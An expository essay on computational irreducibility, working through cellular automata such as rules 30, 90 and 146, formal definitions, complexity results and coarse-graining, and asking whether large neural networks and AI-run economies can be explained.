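# Computational irreducibility as a limit on explaining complex systems

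## Simulation, shortcuts and the argument under examination

A system is computationally irreducible when nobody can find its exact state after n steps with much less computation than working through all n steps takes. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, wrote that he strongly suspected this property to lie behind the vast majority of complex-looking behavior, in nature and elsewhere. If he is right, people who know every rule of a system may still have to run it to see what happens. This limit on prediction suggests a limit on explanation. Perhaps nobody can explain a system that has no such shortcut, and perhaps the large neural networks behind present-day AI are such systems.

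### A pendulum, two ways

Take a weight on a string and push it slightly to one side. Oregon State University gives the standard formula for its angle θ at time t in its physics course material:

θ(t) = θ_max cos(ωt + φ), with ω = √(g/L)

Here θ_max is the widest angle of the swing, L is the length of the string, g is the strength of gravity, and φ sets where in its swing the weight starts. On a one-meter string ω is about 3.13 radians per second, so a full swing takes about two seconds. Putting t = 3,600 into the formula gives the angle after an hour, and putting in t = 31.5 million gives the angle after a year with nearly the same amount of work.

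A slower way is to take the weight's current angle and speed, use the force of gravity to calculate both a thousandth of a second later, and repeat. Simulating an hour of swinging takes 3.6 million repetitions, and a year takes more than 31 billion.

The slow method has three parts that recur below. The *state* of a system is whatever one needs to know about it at a given moment to work out what comes next (for the pendulum, its angle and speed). The *rule* turns each state into the next. A *run* is the sequence of states that follows from a starting state. *Simulation* means finding out what a system does by working through its steps, in the system itself or in a copy. A *shortcut*, such as the cosine formula, answers a question about a system with much less computation than simulation.

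It is an approximate one, though. The derivation replaces sin θ with θ, which is harmless only for small angles. For a pendulum that starts at 5 degrees, the formula gets the duration of a swing right to about one part in 2,000. That sounds excellent until someone asks where the weight will be after an hour, because by then the small errors have added up to most of a full swing. (Mathematicians also have an exact formula, with more elaborate functions than the cosine, so the frictionless pendulum keeps its shortcut either way.)

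### Elementary cellular automata

Other systems have no known formula, and the usual examples are very simple. An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, endless in both directions, each black (1) or white (0). At each time step, every cell takes a new color that depends only on its current color and those of its two immediate neighbors.

Three cells with two possible colors can form 2³ = 8 patterns. A rule assigns a new color to each of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Wolfram numbered them by listing the patterns in a fixed order, writing the new color under each, and reading the result as a binary number. This is rule 30:

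| Left, cell, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New color | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, 00011110, is 30 in binary. Put in words: if a cell or its right neighbor is black, the cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's color; otherwise it takes its left neighbor's color. Starting from a single black cell, the first seven steps look like this, with time running down the page:

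```
step 0   .......#.......
step 1   ......###......
step 2   .....##..#.....
step 3   ....##.####....
step 4   ...##..#...#...
step 5   ..##.####.###..
step 6   .##..#....#..#.
step 7   ##.####..######
```

Anyone can check a cell by hand. At step 1 the middle cell and both its neighbors are black. The pattern 111 gives 0, so the middle cell is white at step 2. Written as binary digits, the rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and so on. The *Rule 30* entry in MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, lists the same sequence.

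Regular stripes appear down the left side as the drawing grows. Much of the rest looks random as far as anyone has continued it. The starting cell's column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, and no simple pattern in it is known.

Rule 254, by contrast, is *reducible*, meaning that it has a shortcut to the exact state after n steps. Under this rule a cell becomes black if any of the three cells in its neighborhood is black. Starting from one black cell, the result is a solid black block that widens by one cell on each side at every step, so after n steps it is 2n + 1 cells wide. A cell is therefore black after a billion steps only if it lies within a billion cells of the start. Both rules fit in eight binary digits, and a reader can't tell from looking at the two tables which rule has a shortcut.

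### Running time

Computer scientists compare methods by how the work grows with the size of the problem, here the number of steps n. They usually ignore constant factors and write O(n²), for instance, for work that grows no faster than n². Work proportional to n² quadruples when n doubles.

The color of rule 30's center cell after n steps depends on three cells in the row above, which depend on five in the row above that, and so on back toward the single black cell at the start. The cells that matter form a diamond, and filling it in directly takes a number of cell updates that grows like n², as Wolfram points out in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019). Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata*, gives the same order of growth for generating an n-by-n table of an automaton's cells. For rule 254, by contrast, finding a cell's color only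 requires comparing two numbers, so the work grows with their number of digits, like the logarithm of n.

On a machine that does a billion elementary operations per second, these differences come to roughly the following.

| Steps n | Work grows like log n | Work grows like n | Work grows like n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 billionths of a second | 1 millionth of a second | 1 thousandth of a second |
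| 1 million | 20 billionths of a second | 1 thousandth of a second | 17 minutes |
| 1 billion | 30 billionths of a second | 1 second | 32 years |

One of Wolfram's prize problems, worth $10,000, is whether any method can find the nth center cell of rule 30 with less than O(n) effort. The obvious method takes n² updates, but a cleverer one might exist. Wolfram compares the problem to computing the digits of π. In 1995 Simon Plouffe surprised people by finding a way to compute the nth digit without computing all the earlier ones, which had been assumed necessary. By Wolfram's account, though, the effort still grows at least in proportion to n.

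### Neural networks and agents

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. The input, such as a piece of text, enters as a list of numbers and passes through a series of steps called layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum (a common one replaces every negative number with zero). The results go into the next layer. The last layer's results represent an answer, such as a probability for each word that might come next in the text.

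Developers start with random weights, run the network on examples, and score the output with an *objective*, the quantity that training is meant to increase or decrease. For a language model, a network that produces text, the basic objective measures how badly it predicted the next word of an existing passage. Software then uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would improve the score. It makes all those changes at once and repeats the process on new examples an enormous number of times. The result is a list of millions or even trillions of numbers, according to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

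The same paper notes that neural networks consist entirely of mathematics and code. Someone with a network's weights therefore has the complete rule it follows, which is unusual for a complicated system. A meteorologist, for example, has to worry about whether the equations match the air. According to the paper, prediction is limited mostly because the networks are hard to make sense of. Researchers often cannot use existing theory to specify in advance when a network will cope with new inputs or stay reliable.

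A language model generating text can be described in terms of states and rules. The state is the text so far, and the rule is the network, usually together with a random draw among the likely next words. The run is the text produced, one word or piece of a word at a time.

AI models can now run for a long time as *agents*, which are models with access to tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Software carries out the actions that the model's output calls for and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI set around 10,000 agents to work on August 28, 2026 on a famous open question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and had a proof within 88 hours. An economy run by AI systems would be a much larger system, with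 agents buying, selling, hiring and planning in response to one another. Its state would include the state of every agent, along with every price, contract and stock of goods.

### The argument

These pieces fit together into an argument that starts with computation and ends with explanation:

1. Some systems have no shortcut. The only way to learn what they will do is to simulate them.
2. An explanation of a behavior must be shorter than a simulation of it.
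3. Large neural networks, and economies run by AI systems, are systems without a shortcut.
4. Therefore large neural networks and AI-run economies have no explanation.

Premise 1 is the plainest form of Wolfram's claim that many common systems have behavior nobody can determine except by something like explicit simulation.

Premise 2 is appealing because of cases like the pendulum. A table of 3.6 million angles records an hour of swinging, but most people would say that the formula explains the swinging and the table does not. Wolfram similarly holds in his book that any traditional kind of theory about a system requires a shortcut that involves much less computation.

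Premise 3 applies a claim about rows of colored cells to AI. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026), a paper on large language models, attributes to Wolfram the view that forcing machine learning to be understandable would cut it off from the power of irreducible processes. The paper uses a separate argument to reach a stronger conclusion, that the valuable part of what these models can do is exactly the part nobody can explain. It still defends research into the internal workings of networks as a way to narrow the most dangerous blind spots and gain causal understanding of particular parts.

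The conclusion matters in practice because institutions increasingly rely on systems they are expected to explain. A hospital or public agency that acts on a model's output may have to tell the person affected why. If statement 4 is true, it can honestly say only that it ran the model and got that output.

The argument depends heavily on what "shorter" means in premise 2. It may refer to the length of a text, to computing time, or to the effort of a human reader, and an explanation that is shorter in one of these senses may not be shorter in the others.

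In Rule 30, a short description can specify a long computation. The table of eight colors, the instruction to start from one black cell, and a number n describe the whole run, and a program of about a dozen lines will print it, but the computation grows like n². Nersissian's paper has a less obvious case. One can write a diagonal line of cells from one automaton's drawing as a combination of diagonals from another's, and choose which automaton supplies them. A description that names fewer diagonals is shorter but can still take more work to evaluate.

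The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI's agents produced is 166 pages long. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have so far learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that "the paper is not written for humans". He also thought the proof could help advance the field after serious rewriting, which implies that at least part of the problem is the writing rather than the length.

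A more extreme case is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced the proof after working with the company's model Claude. He released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organization that develops Lean declared full confidence in the proof the day after the announcement, though the code is too long for any person to digest. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge said that much of the material could prove unnecessary and that the argument might simplify substantially, so the theorem may not need such a long proof. Until someone does that work, nobody has a readable account of why the proof holds,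 even though a machine can verify it in a day or so.

The accuracy a question demands can also change the answer under all three senses of "shorter". There is no known quick way to find the exact color of rule 30's center cell at a given distant step. But "about half" is an adequate answer to what share of the center cells are black. Wolfram ran the rule for a billion steps and counted 500,025,038 black center cells and 499,974,962 white ones. Whether the two shares become exactly equal in the long run is another of his prize problems.

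## Computational irreducibility

Premise 1, that some systems have no shortcut, is older than the rule 30 prizes. Isaac Newton wrote in 1684 that finding exact and easily calculated laws for many planets pulling on one another "exceeds, if I am not mistaken, the force of any human mind". According to Wolfram Science's *History [of computational irreducibility]*, though, most scientists blamed such failures on poor models or a lack of cleverness and kept expecting a formula. Wolfram began to doubt this in the early 1980s, when he had trouble finding formulas for cellular automata even though he knew their rules completely.

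### Wolfram's thesis

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, treated physical systems as computers, because they turn a starting state into later states by fixed laws, much as a computer turns input into output. Predicting a system faster than it runs requires a calculation more sophisticated than the one the system performs. Such a calculation is easy to find for a pendulum. But some systems are *universal*, meaning that with the right starting state they can carry out any computation that any computer can. Wolfram argued that because no more sophisticated calculation is available for these systems, we can find out what they do only by simulating or observing them.

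People can build universal computers out of electric circuits, chemical reactions and gases of hard spheres. Wolfram conceded that these constructions are arcane, and that hard problems would be rare if they arose only there. His thesis was that hard problems are common. He had no proof, but he pointed out that scientists study many systems only by simulating them, and in the caption to drawings of seven automata he called four "probably" irreducible. According to *Explorations in the Cellular Microworld*, an article on his work, he also held that a system need not be universal to be irreducible.

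In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram gave a more general reason for irreducibility, the *principle of computational equivalence*. It holds that almost all processes whose behavior is not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. If so, rule 30, a turbulent river and the brain of the person trying to predict them are equally sophisticated, so nobody can do the more powerful computation that a shortcut would need.

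The best evidence for the principle is that very simple systems have turned out to be universal. A *Turing machine* is an idealized computer whose head moves along a tape, reading and rewriting one symbol at a time by following a fixed table. According to Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize*, Marvin Minsky found a universal one in the early 1960s whose table has 28 entries. In 2007 Wolfram offered a prize for determining whether a machine with only six entries is universal, and within months a proof that it is universal won the prize.

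Whether a system counts as universal depends partly on how much computation is allowed in preparing its initial state and reading off the result. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) includes an example in which even a trivial automaton can simulate a universal computer if there is no limit on the computation used to read the result.

Universality also doesn't rule out shortcuts. When he announced the prizes, Wolfram wrote that universality means some starting state reproduces a given computation. It doesn't settle what happens from any particular starting state, or how long it takes to find out. Rule 110, another elementary cellular automaton, is universal, but a row of white cells stays white forever under it.

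### Rule 90 and its shortcut

Under rule 90 a cell becomes black when exactly one of its two neighbors is black, and white otherwise. Its own color plays no part. From one black cell, the first six steps look like this:

```
step 0   ......#......
step 1   .....#.#.....
step 2   ....#...#....
step 3   ...#.#.#.#...
step 4   ..#.......#..
step 5   .#.#.....#.#.
step 6   #...#...#...#
```

After a few hundred steps the drawing becomes an intricate pattern of triangles within triangles, but anyone can work out the value of a distant cell in seconds.

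Steps of rule 90 can be combined. A cell's color after two steps depends on the original colors of the cells two places to its left and right, and on two copies of its own original color. The two copies cancel because the result depends only on whether the number of black cells is odd or even. Two steps are therefore equivalent to one step of a similar rule that uses the cells two places away. By the same reasoning, four steps are equivalent to one step that uses the cells four places away, eight steps to one that uses the cells eight places away, and so on through the powers of two.

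Six steps are therefore a jump of four followed by a jump of two. The jump of four replaces the single black cell with two, one four places left of the center and one four places right. The jump of two replaces each of these with cells two places to its left and right. This puts black cells six left, two left, two right and six right of the center, as in the bottom row of the drawing.

This gives a test for any single cell. At step t, only every second cell, starting from the left end of the pattern, can be black. If these cells are numbered k = 0, 1, 2, up to t, cell k is black exactly when the binomial coefficient C(t, k), the number of ways to choose k things out of t, is odd. C(t, k) is odd exactly when t has a 1 in every binary place where k has a 1. This is because k is the sum of the jumps that went right, so it can only use powers of two that t contains.

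Take t = 6, which is 110 in binary.

- For k = 2, or 010, the only 1 is in a place where 6 also has a 1. C(6, 2) is 15, which is odd, so the cell is black.
- For k = 1, or 001, the 1 is in the last place, where 6 has a 0. C(6, 1) is 6, which is even, so the cell is white.

For t = 1000, which is 1111101000 in binary, and k = 8, which is 1000, the cell lies 984 places left of the center. The only 1 in k is in the fourth place from the right, and t also has a 1 there, so the cell is black. The shortcut requires comparing ten binary digits, while direct simulation takes about a million cell updates.

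### Rule 30 and the state of the prize questions

It is possible to jump ahead in rule 90 because the rule only adds. Let p, q and r be the colors of the left neighbor, the cell itself and the right neighbor, with black as 1 and white as 0. Under both rules, the new color is black if a certain total is odd and white if it is even. For rule 90 the total is p + r. For rule 30 it is p + q + r + qr, which includes a product.

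The difficulty of rule 30 comes entirely from the product qr. Without it, the rule would be rule 150, for which, as Wolfram notes, there is a complete algebraic theory. For example, a cell in the column beside rule 150's center is black exactly when its row number in binary ends in an odd number of zeros. Counting the starting row as row 1, row 8 is 1000, which ends in three zeros, so the cell is black. Composing rule 30 with itself to get two steps, four steps and so on produces ever longer expressions, and Wolfram has seen no sign that they simplify in a way that saves work.

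Part of rule 30's pattern is still orderly. At the right-hand end of successive rows, the runs of black cells have lengths 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 6, and Rowland (2006) proved in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* that these lengths follow a nested pattern that never becomes periodic. The center column shows no such order. All three of Wolfram's 2019 prize questions concern this column. One is whether it ever settles into a repeating cycle, and the other two, already described, are about equal shares of black and white and about computing effort.

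Mathematicians have made the most progress on repetition. In 1986 Erica Jen proved that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. Her argument uses the fact that, in rule 30, a cell, the cell below it and its right neighbor determine its left neighbor. Two adjacent columns therefore determine everything to their left. If both repeated, the whole left side would have to repeat, which is impossible because the starting row has a single black cell. Nobody knows how to extend the argument to a single column.

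Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, shows that if a rule 30 run starts with a finite, nonzero number of black cells, no column ever settles permanently on a single color. The result depends on the product term. Under rule 90, which lacks that term, a start with one black cell on each side of the center keeps the center white forever. The paper leaves open whether a column could end up alternating between two colors or repeating a longer cycle. It is a single-author preprint, and software has checked only parts of the proof.

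Running the rule can't settle whether its center column ever repeats. The column doesn't repeat in its first billion steps, but Wolfram found a four-color automaton whose center column looks random for about 250 steps and then stays fixed for at least a million more.

*Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves a result related to the question of equal shares of black and white. If a fair coin toss sets the color of each cell in the starting row, then each cell is black with probability exactly one half at every later step. This is because Rule 30 adds the left neighbor's color to whatever the other two cells contribute, and adding a fair coin toss to anything gives a fair coin toss. The argument doesn't apply when the starting row has a single black cell, because its colors aren't random.

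Only the question about effort bears directly on irreducibility. Wolfram tried to train a neural network to predict rule 30's center column and failed, and his statistical tests found no significant departure from randomness. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out the smallest shortcuts of one kind, devices with a fixed number of internal states that read the binary digits of n, starting from the last, and then output the color of cell n. Such a device needs only four states for the column beside rule 150's center, but at least 8,191 for rule 30's center column. This is far from proving that no shortcut exists, and the paper leaves all three prize questions unanswered.

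The self-published *Rule 30 Resolved* claimed a resolution in March 2026, but Condrey still treated the question of repetition as open that September. Any statement that a mathematical problem is unsolved now needs a date, because Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that people using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September 2026.

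### A definition that holds up

The idea that an irreducible system has "no shortcut" is hard to define precisely. A natural definition is that a system is irreducible if the only way to find its nth state is to go through all the earlier states. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) explains why this fails. A program could simulate rule 30 with black and white swapped throughout, then swap them back at the very end. It would never produce any of the earlier states, so rule 30 would not count as irreducible under this definition, even though the program saves no work.

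Speed alone isn't enough to define irreducibility either. Even if no program finds the nth state faster than simulation does, a program might take just as long while doing something entirely different, so one wouldn't have to follow the system's path. Zwirn and Delahaye also considered and dropped a definition based on logical depth, the computing time needed to produce an object from its shortest description. That measure allows a different short program for each state, whereas irreducibility is about whether one program can find every state quickly, because for any single n the fastest program simply prints the answer.

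Their own definition has four steps:

1. A *simulating program* for a system takes a number n and writes out the system's states in order until it reaches state n.
2. A simulating program is *efficient* if no other simulating program for the same system beats it by more than a constant factor.
3. An *approximate simulation* takes n and writes out a series of intermediate results, one for each state. A single helper program can turn each result into the corresponding true state, in far less time than an efficient simulating program spends on an average step.
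4. The system is *irreducible* if every program that finds the nth state for every n is an approximate simulation.

The color-swapping program is no longer a counterexample, because a helper can swap the colors back at each step. The definition also implies the limit on speed. By step 4, any program that finds every state of an irreducible system is an approximate simulation. It becomes a full simulation if one pauses it whenever an intermediate result appears, runs the helper, writes down the true state and lets the program continue. The pauses add only a small fraction of the time that simulation takes, so if the original program were much faster than an efficient simulation, the new one would be too, which is impossible by step 2.

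Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, repaired step 3 by letting the helper take about as long as a simulation step. A row of rule 30 is about 2n cells wide, and an average simulation step takes time proportional to n, so a helper far faster than a step cannot write out the row. Zwirn also split the definition in two. A system is strongly irreducible if one must follow its path for every n, and irreducible if this holds for infinitely many n. The weaker definition covers, for instance, a sequence in which every second value is 1 and the others come from a strongly irreducible function.

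The main objection to the definition is that nobody knows how many functions satisfy it. Zwirn and Delahaye proved what follows if a system is irreducible, but left proving that any particular system is irreducible as an open problem. Their candidates were the powers of 2 written in base 10, the factorials (n! = 1 × 2 × 3 × ... × n), the prime numbers, and rules 30 and 110. Two years later Zwirn pointed out that one can compute n! without computing the smaller factorials, because its factors can be multiplied in any order, and that one can compute a power of 3 while skipping many of the smaller powers. The 2013 paper offers new candidates, also without proof. One is the number of starting patterns, among the first n in some list, that are still alive after n steps of the Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton.

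Zwirn and Delahaye end by speculating that if the process that leads from neurons to consciousness is irreducible, nobody could understand consciousness. They reason that understanding a phenomenon means being able to predict its outcome or at least anticipate it. That inference needs premise 2 as well as premise 1. Their theorem concerns running time and has no bearing on whether understanding requires prediction.

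### What mathematicians have proven

The *time hierarchy theorem* proves that some functions can't be sped up much. Its proof numbers all computer programs and defines a function that takes a program's number, runs that program on its own number for up to some time limit, and returns the opposite of its answer. No program that always finishes within the limit can compute this function, because it would give the wrong answer for its own number. A program with slightly more time can compute it by running the other programs and reversing their answers. For example, Zwirn and Delahaye note that some functions can be computed in time n² log² n but not in time n².

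The same reasoning applies to a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. No replacement can do the same job faster by more than a factor of about log² n. This is the strongest support for premise 1, and it depends on no unproven assumption. But the limit applies to a single method that must work for every program. Many individual programs have large shortcuts, including any program that simulates rule 90 cell by cell.

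Other theorems limit how literally we can take "no shortcut". By the *linear speed-up theorem*, one can make almost any Turing machine faster by any constant factor, for instance by letting it handle several symbols at once. This is why step 2 of the definition ignores constant factors. Manuel Blum proved that some artificial problems have no best program, because for every program that solves one, there is another that is much faster. Zwirn therefore restricts the definition to functions that have a best program.

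People have proven more about rule 110 than about any other elementary automaton. Its pattern contains small structures that persist, move and collide, and Matthew Cook used them as components to show that the rule is universal. But his construction takes exponentially long to imitate a computer, so it gives little information about how hard the rule's near future is to predict. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a much faster construction and used it to prove that predicting rule 110 is *P-complete*.

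The class P consists of the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Predicting a cell of rule 110 from a given starting row belongs to P, since simulating n steps takes about n² updates. A problem is P-complete if it is in P and every other problem in P can be quickly translated into it. If using many processors at once could solve one P-complete problem dramatically faster, it could do the same for every problem in P.

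Most computer scientists believe that P-complete problems are inherently serial. With one processor per cell, a computer can produce a whole row of rule 110 in a single step. A thousand rows still take a thousand steps this way, and few expect a method that needs only a hundred or so for such problems in general, however many processors it uses.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a paper about problems that resist parallel computing, concludes from rule 110's universality that finding a cell requires simulating each step "without shortcuts". The proof doesn't establish this, for two reasons. First, P-complete problems are believed to be serial, but this is unproven. Second, P-completeness limits how much parallel processors can help with arbitrary starting rows, so a method might still do less total work on a single processor. Wolfram expects savings of this kind even for rule 30. Only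 some of the conceivable patches of cells ever occur in its pattern, and he doesn't doubt that this can be used to find the nth center cell with less than n² effort.

Nobody has proven that rule 30 is irreducible, or that most complex-looking systems are, partly because such proofs are very hard to find. Wolfram notes that almost all the known lower bounds on the effort particular computations need are weak, amounting to observations such as that a program must at least read all the digits of n.

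Looking complex is also poor evidence of irreducibility. When the powers of 3 are written in base 6, one per row, the digits soon look disordered. The rows are successive states of a cellular automaton, because multiplying by 3 in base 6 is a local operation. Each new digit is half the old digit to its right, rounded down, plus 3 if the old digit in its own place is odd. For example, 27, which is 43 in base 6, becomes 213, which is 81. Yet this automaton has a shortcut. Squaring 3 four times gives 9, 81, 6,561 and 43,046,721, which is the sixteenth power of 3. In general, the number of multiplications needed to reach the nth power grows like log n, though each involves long numbers. Someone who saw only the rows of digits, and didn't know that they were powers of 3, would have little reason to suspect a shortcut.

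Israeli and Goldenfeld found another kind of exception, in automata that look irreducible but have coarser properties that people can predict.

### Shortcuts that only some people have

In 1996 the cryptographers Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner used repeated squaring to build a *time-lock puzzle*, which locks a message so that nobody can open it until a certain amount of computing has been done. The sender multiplies two large primes and publishes the product N but not the primes. To recover the key, the recipient starts with 2 and squares it a set number of times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by N.

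With N = 77 and ten squarings, the sequence is:

2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16

The answer is 16. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors are of little help. (Here the numbers soon repeat because 77 is tiny. With an N of several hundred digits, cycles are ordinarily far too long to find.)

Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can find the remainder more quickly. Squaring 2 ten times raises it to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Multiplying 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 gives 60, and by Euler's theorem, 2⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 77. Multiples of 60 can therefore be subtracted from the exponent without changing the remainder. Since 1,024 is 17 × 60 + 4, the answer is 2⁴, which is 16.

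The sender saves far more work in a real puzzle, which might require a trillion squarings with an N of 2,048 binary digits. The sender can reduce the exponent with about 40 squarings and a few multiplications, then get the key with only a few thousand more operations. As far as anyone knows, the recipient must either do all trillion squarings or find the two primes, which no known method can do on today's computers for an N of that size. Nobody has proven that finding the primes is hard, or that there is no other shortcut.

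Under Zwirn and Delahaye's definition this system is not irreducible, because for any given N a fast program exists, which is the sender's method with the two primes written into it. That program exists even if everyone has forgotten the primes. The recipient still has no available way to get the answer except squaring a trillion times. So "nobody can predict this system" may mean that no fast program exists, or only that nobody has one. For rule 30 only the second is established, and only for the methods people have found so far.

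## Whether coarser descriptions restore predictability

A system with no shortcut for predicting its exact state may still have one for predicting a coarser description. Irreducibility concerns the exact state, such as the color of every cell in a row of rule 30, and people rarely need that much detail. A weather forecast, for example, can be useful if it gives tomorrow's temperature to within a degree or two, without the position of every air molecule. *Coarse-graining* means replacing a detailed description with one that merges many states into one. Temperature is a coarse-grained description because many different molecular motions give the same reading.

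### Merging cells into blocks

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on the 256 elementary cellular automata. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Cut the row into blocks of N cells.
2. Choose a merging, which assigns one color to each of the 2^N possible block patterns. Each block then becomes a single cell of a coarser row.
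3. Look for a rule under which one step of the coarser row matches N steps of the original. For every possible starting row, running the original for N steps and then merging must give the same result as merging first and then taking one coarse step.

Most mergings fail at step 3. If two rows look identical after merging but their merged successors N steps later differ, no rule for the coarse cells can produce both results. A merging that passes gives the coarse colors exactly at every later coarse step, but leaves out everything else.

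Rule 146 is one of their examples. Under this rule a white cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbors is black, and a black cell stays black only if both of its neighbors are black. The patterns it produces look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three and made a coarse cell black only when all three cells in the block are black. Here are three steps from a short starting row with white cells on both sides:

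```
         rule 146 in blocks of three      merged
step 0   .#. ### ### ### .## ...          .###..
step 1   #.. .## ### ##. ... #..
step 2   .#. #.# ### #.# ..# .#.
step 3   ... ... ### ... ##. ..#          ..#...
```

The merged row goes from three black cells to one. Rule 128 does the same in a single step, because it makes a cell black only if the cell and both its neighbors are black.

This works for every starting row, and one can prove it by hand. Suppose three neighboring cells are black. If the middle one had been white a step earlier, exactly one of its neighbors would have been black then, and that neighbor would have turned white because it had a white cell beside it. So the middle cell was black, and it stayed black only because both its neighbors were black. Those neighbors also stayed black, so the cells beyond them were black too. Three black cells in a row therefore always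 come from five a step earlier, those five from seven a step before that, and so on.

Three neighboring cells are all black after a million steps exactly when the 2,000,003 cells centered on them were all black at the start. Checking those starting cells takes far less work than a direct simulation, which requires about a trillion cell updates.

The coarse description leaves out the rest of the pattern, including the three black cells at the right of the bottom row. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced one block of cells in rule 146's starting row with another that merges to the same color. The difference spread through the pattern without limit, but the coarse row stayed the same.

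### What the experiments found

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and the versions with black and white swapped. Rule 30 is the usual example of irreducibility.

Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed to coarse-grain 16 of the elementary rules because they lacked computing power. There are 65,536 ways to merge blocks of four cells into two colors, and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, covered every block size up to seven on a laptop by using a search that abandons hopeless mergings early. They found 56 new coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another, but none for those 16 rules.

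Israeli and Goldenfeld had a reason to expect larger blocks to work. The rule table for blocks of N cells becomes enormous as N grows, but it must be full of regularities because the eight digits of the original rule generate all of it. In their experiments on randomly generated tables, more regular tables were more likely to have a valid merging. They did not prove that this makes nearly every automaton mergeable at some scale.

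The figure of 240 also overstates how much became predictable. Rule 110 matters most here because it is universal. Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained it using blocks of five cells, making a block black only if it is 01010. Rule 110 never produces that sequence, so it can appear only in the starting row. After one coarse step the whole coarse row is white and stays white, as under rule 0. This description is correct, but it shows only that 01010 will not appear after the starting row. Song and Grochow note that every coarse-graining to rule 0 works this way, by marking a block the original rule never produces.

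*Prediction* (2010) cites the experiments as showing that rule 110 "becomes relatively simple and predictable". This overstates the result. Israeli and Goldenfeld granted that the example might seem trivial and looked for better ones. Their coarse automaton with blocks of 12 cells drops 1,131 of rule 110's 4,096 block patterns but keeps all of its long-term behavior, so it is as complex as the original. They had more success with a universal automaton of 14 colors designed by Albert and Culik. Its designers had left part of the rule table blank, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the blanks with an instruction to keep the cell's color. Merging pairs of cells then gave a four-color automaton in which nothing ever changes. It correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure and omits everything that happens around them.

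Some coarse-grainings are more informative. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic, in which a black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Merging pairs of cells by the number of cars they contain gives three colors, which correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

### Prediction as a matter of degree

The philosopher Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, drew a general conclusion from results like these. His argument runs as follows:

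1. Wolfram's statements leave open what "irreducible" means. One can read it in terms of the halting problem, running time or NP-hardness.
2. On each reading, irreducibility rules out prediction only for all cases, over unlimited time or at full precision.
3. Real predictions never meet these standards, and scientists count many of them as successful.
4. Therefore a system can be irreducible and still be predictable.

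Premise 2 carries most of the weight, and the support for it differs from one reading to the next.

The *halting problem* is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved that no single method can do this in every case. If irreducibility means being subject to this limit, it rules out only a universal method, and scientists may still have many methods that each work for a broad range of cases.

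If irreducibility concerns running time, as in the definition by Zwirn and Delahaye, it describes how work grows as the number of steps n goes to infinity. Tabatabaei Ghomi's example is a colony of bacteria that doubles every generation. Finding its size after n generations takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions if a program adds one for each bacterium, but only about n steps if it doubles repeatedly. Yet an inefficient version of the doubling program can be slower than the counting program for the first ten generations. So over a limited period, a program that is worse in the long run can finish first and serve as a predictor. This gives little help with long runs. A program twice as fast as a system needs six months to predict the system's next year, which is hardly a shortcut.

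No known method solves *NP-hard* problems in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The standard example is finding the shortest route through a set of towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites a calculation that a computer using every atom in the universe as a processor would need 10⁶² centuries to find the best route through 100 towns by exhaustive search. But many NP-hard problems have quick methods that come close to the best answer, and he argues that this is enough for prediction. Other NP-hard problems are hard even to approximate. One is finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another, where mathematicians have proven that even roughly estimating the group's size is NP-hard in general.

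He also relies on Israeli and Goldenfeld to argue that irreducibility, however defined, disappears under coarse-graining. Their results support the weaker claim that it sometimes disappears, and then only for questions the coarse description can answer. His example is the reduction of rule 110 to rule 0, but nobody had found any coarse-graining of rule 30.

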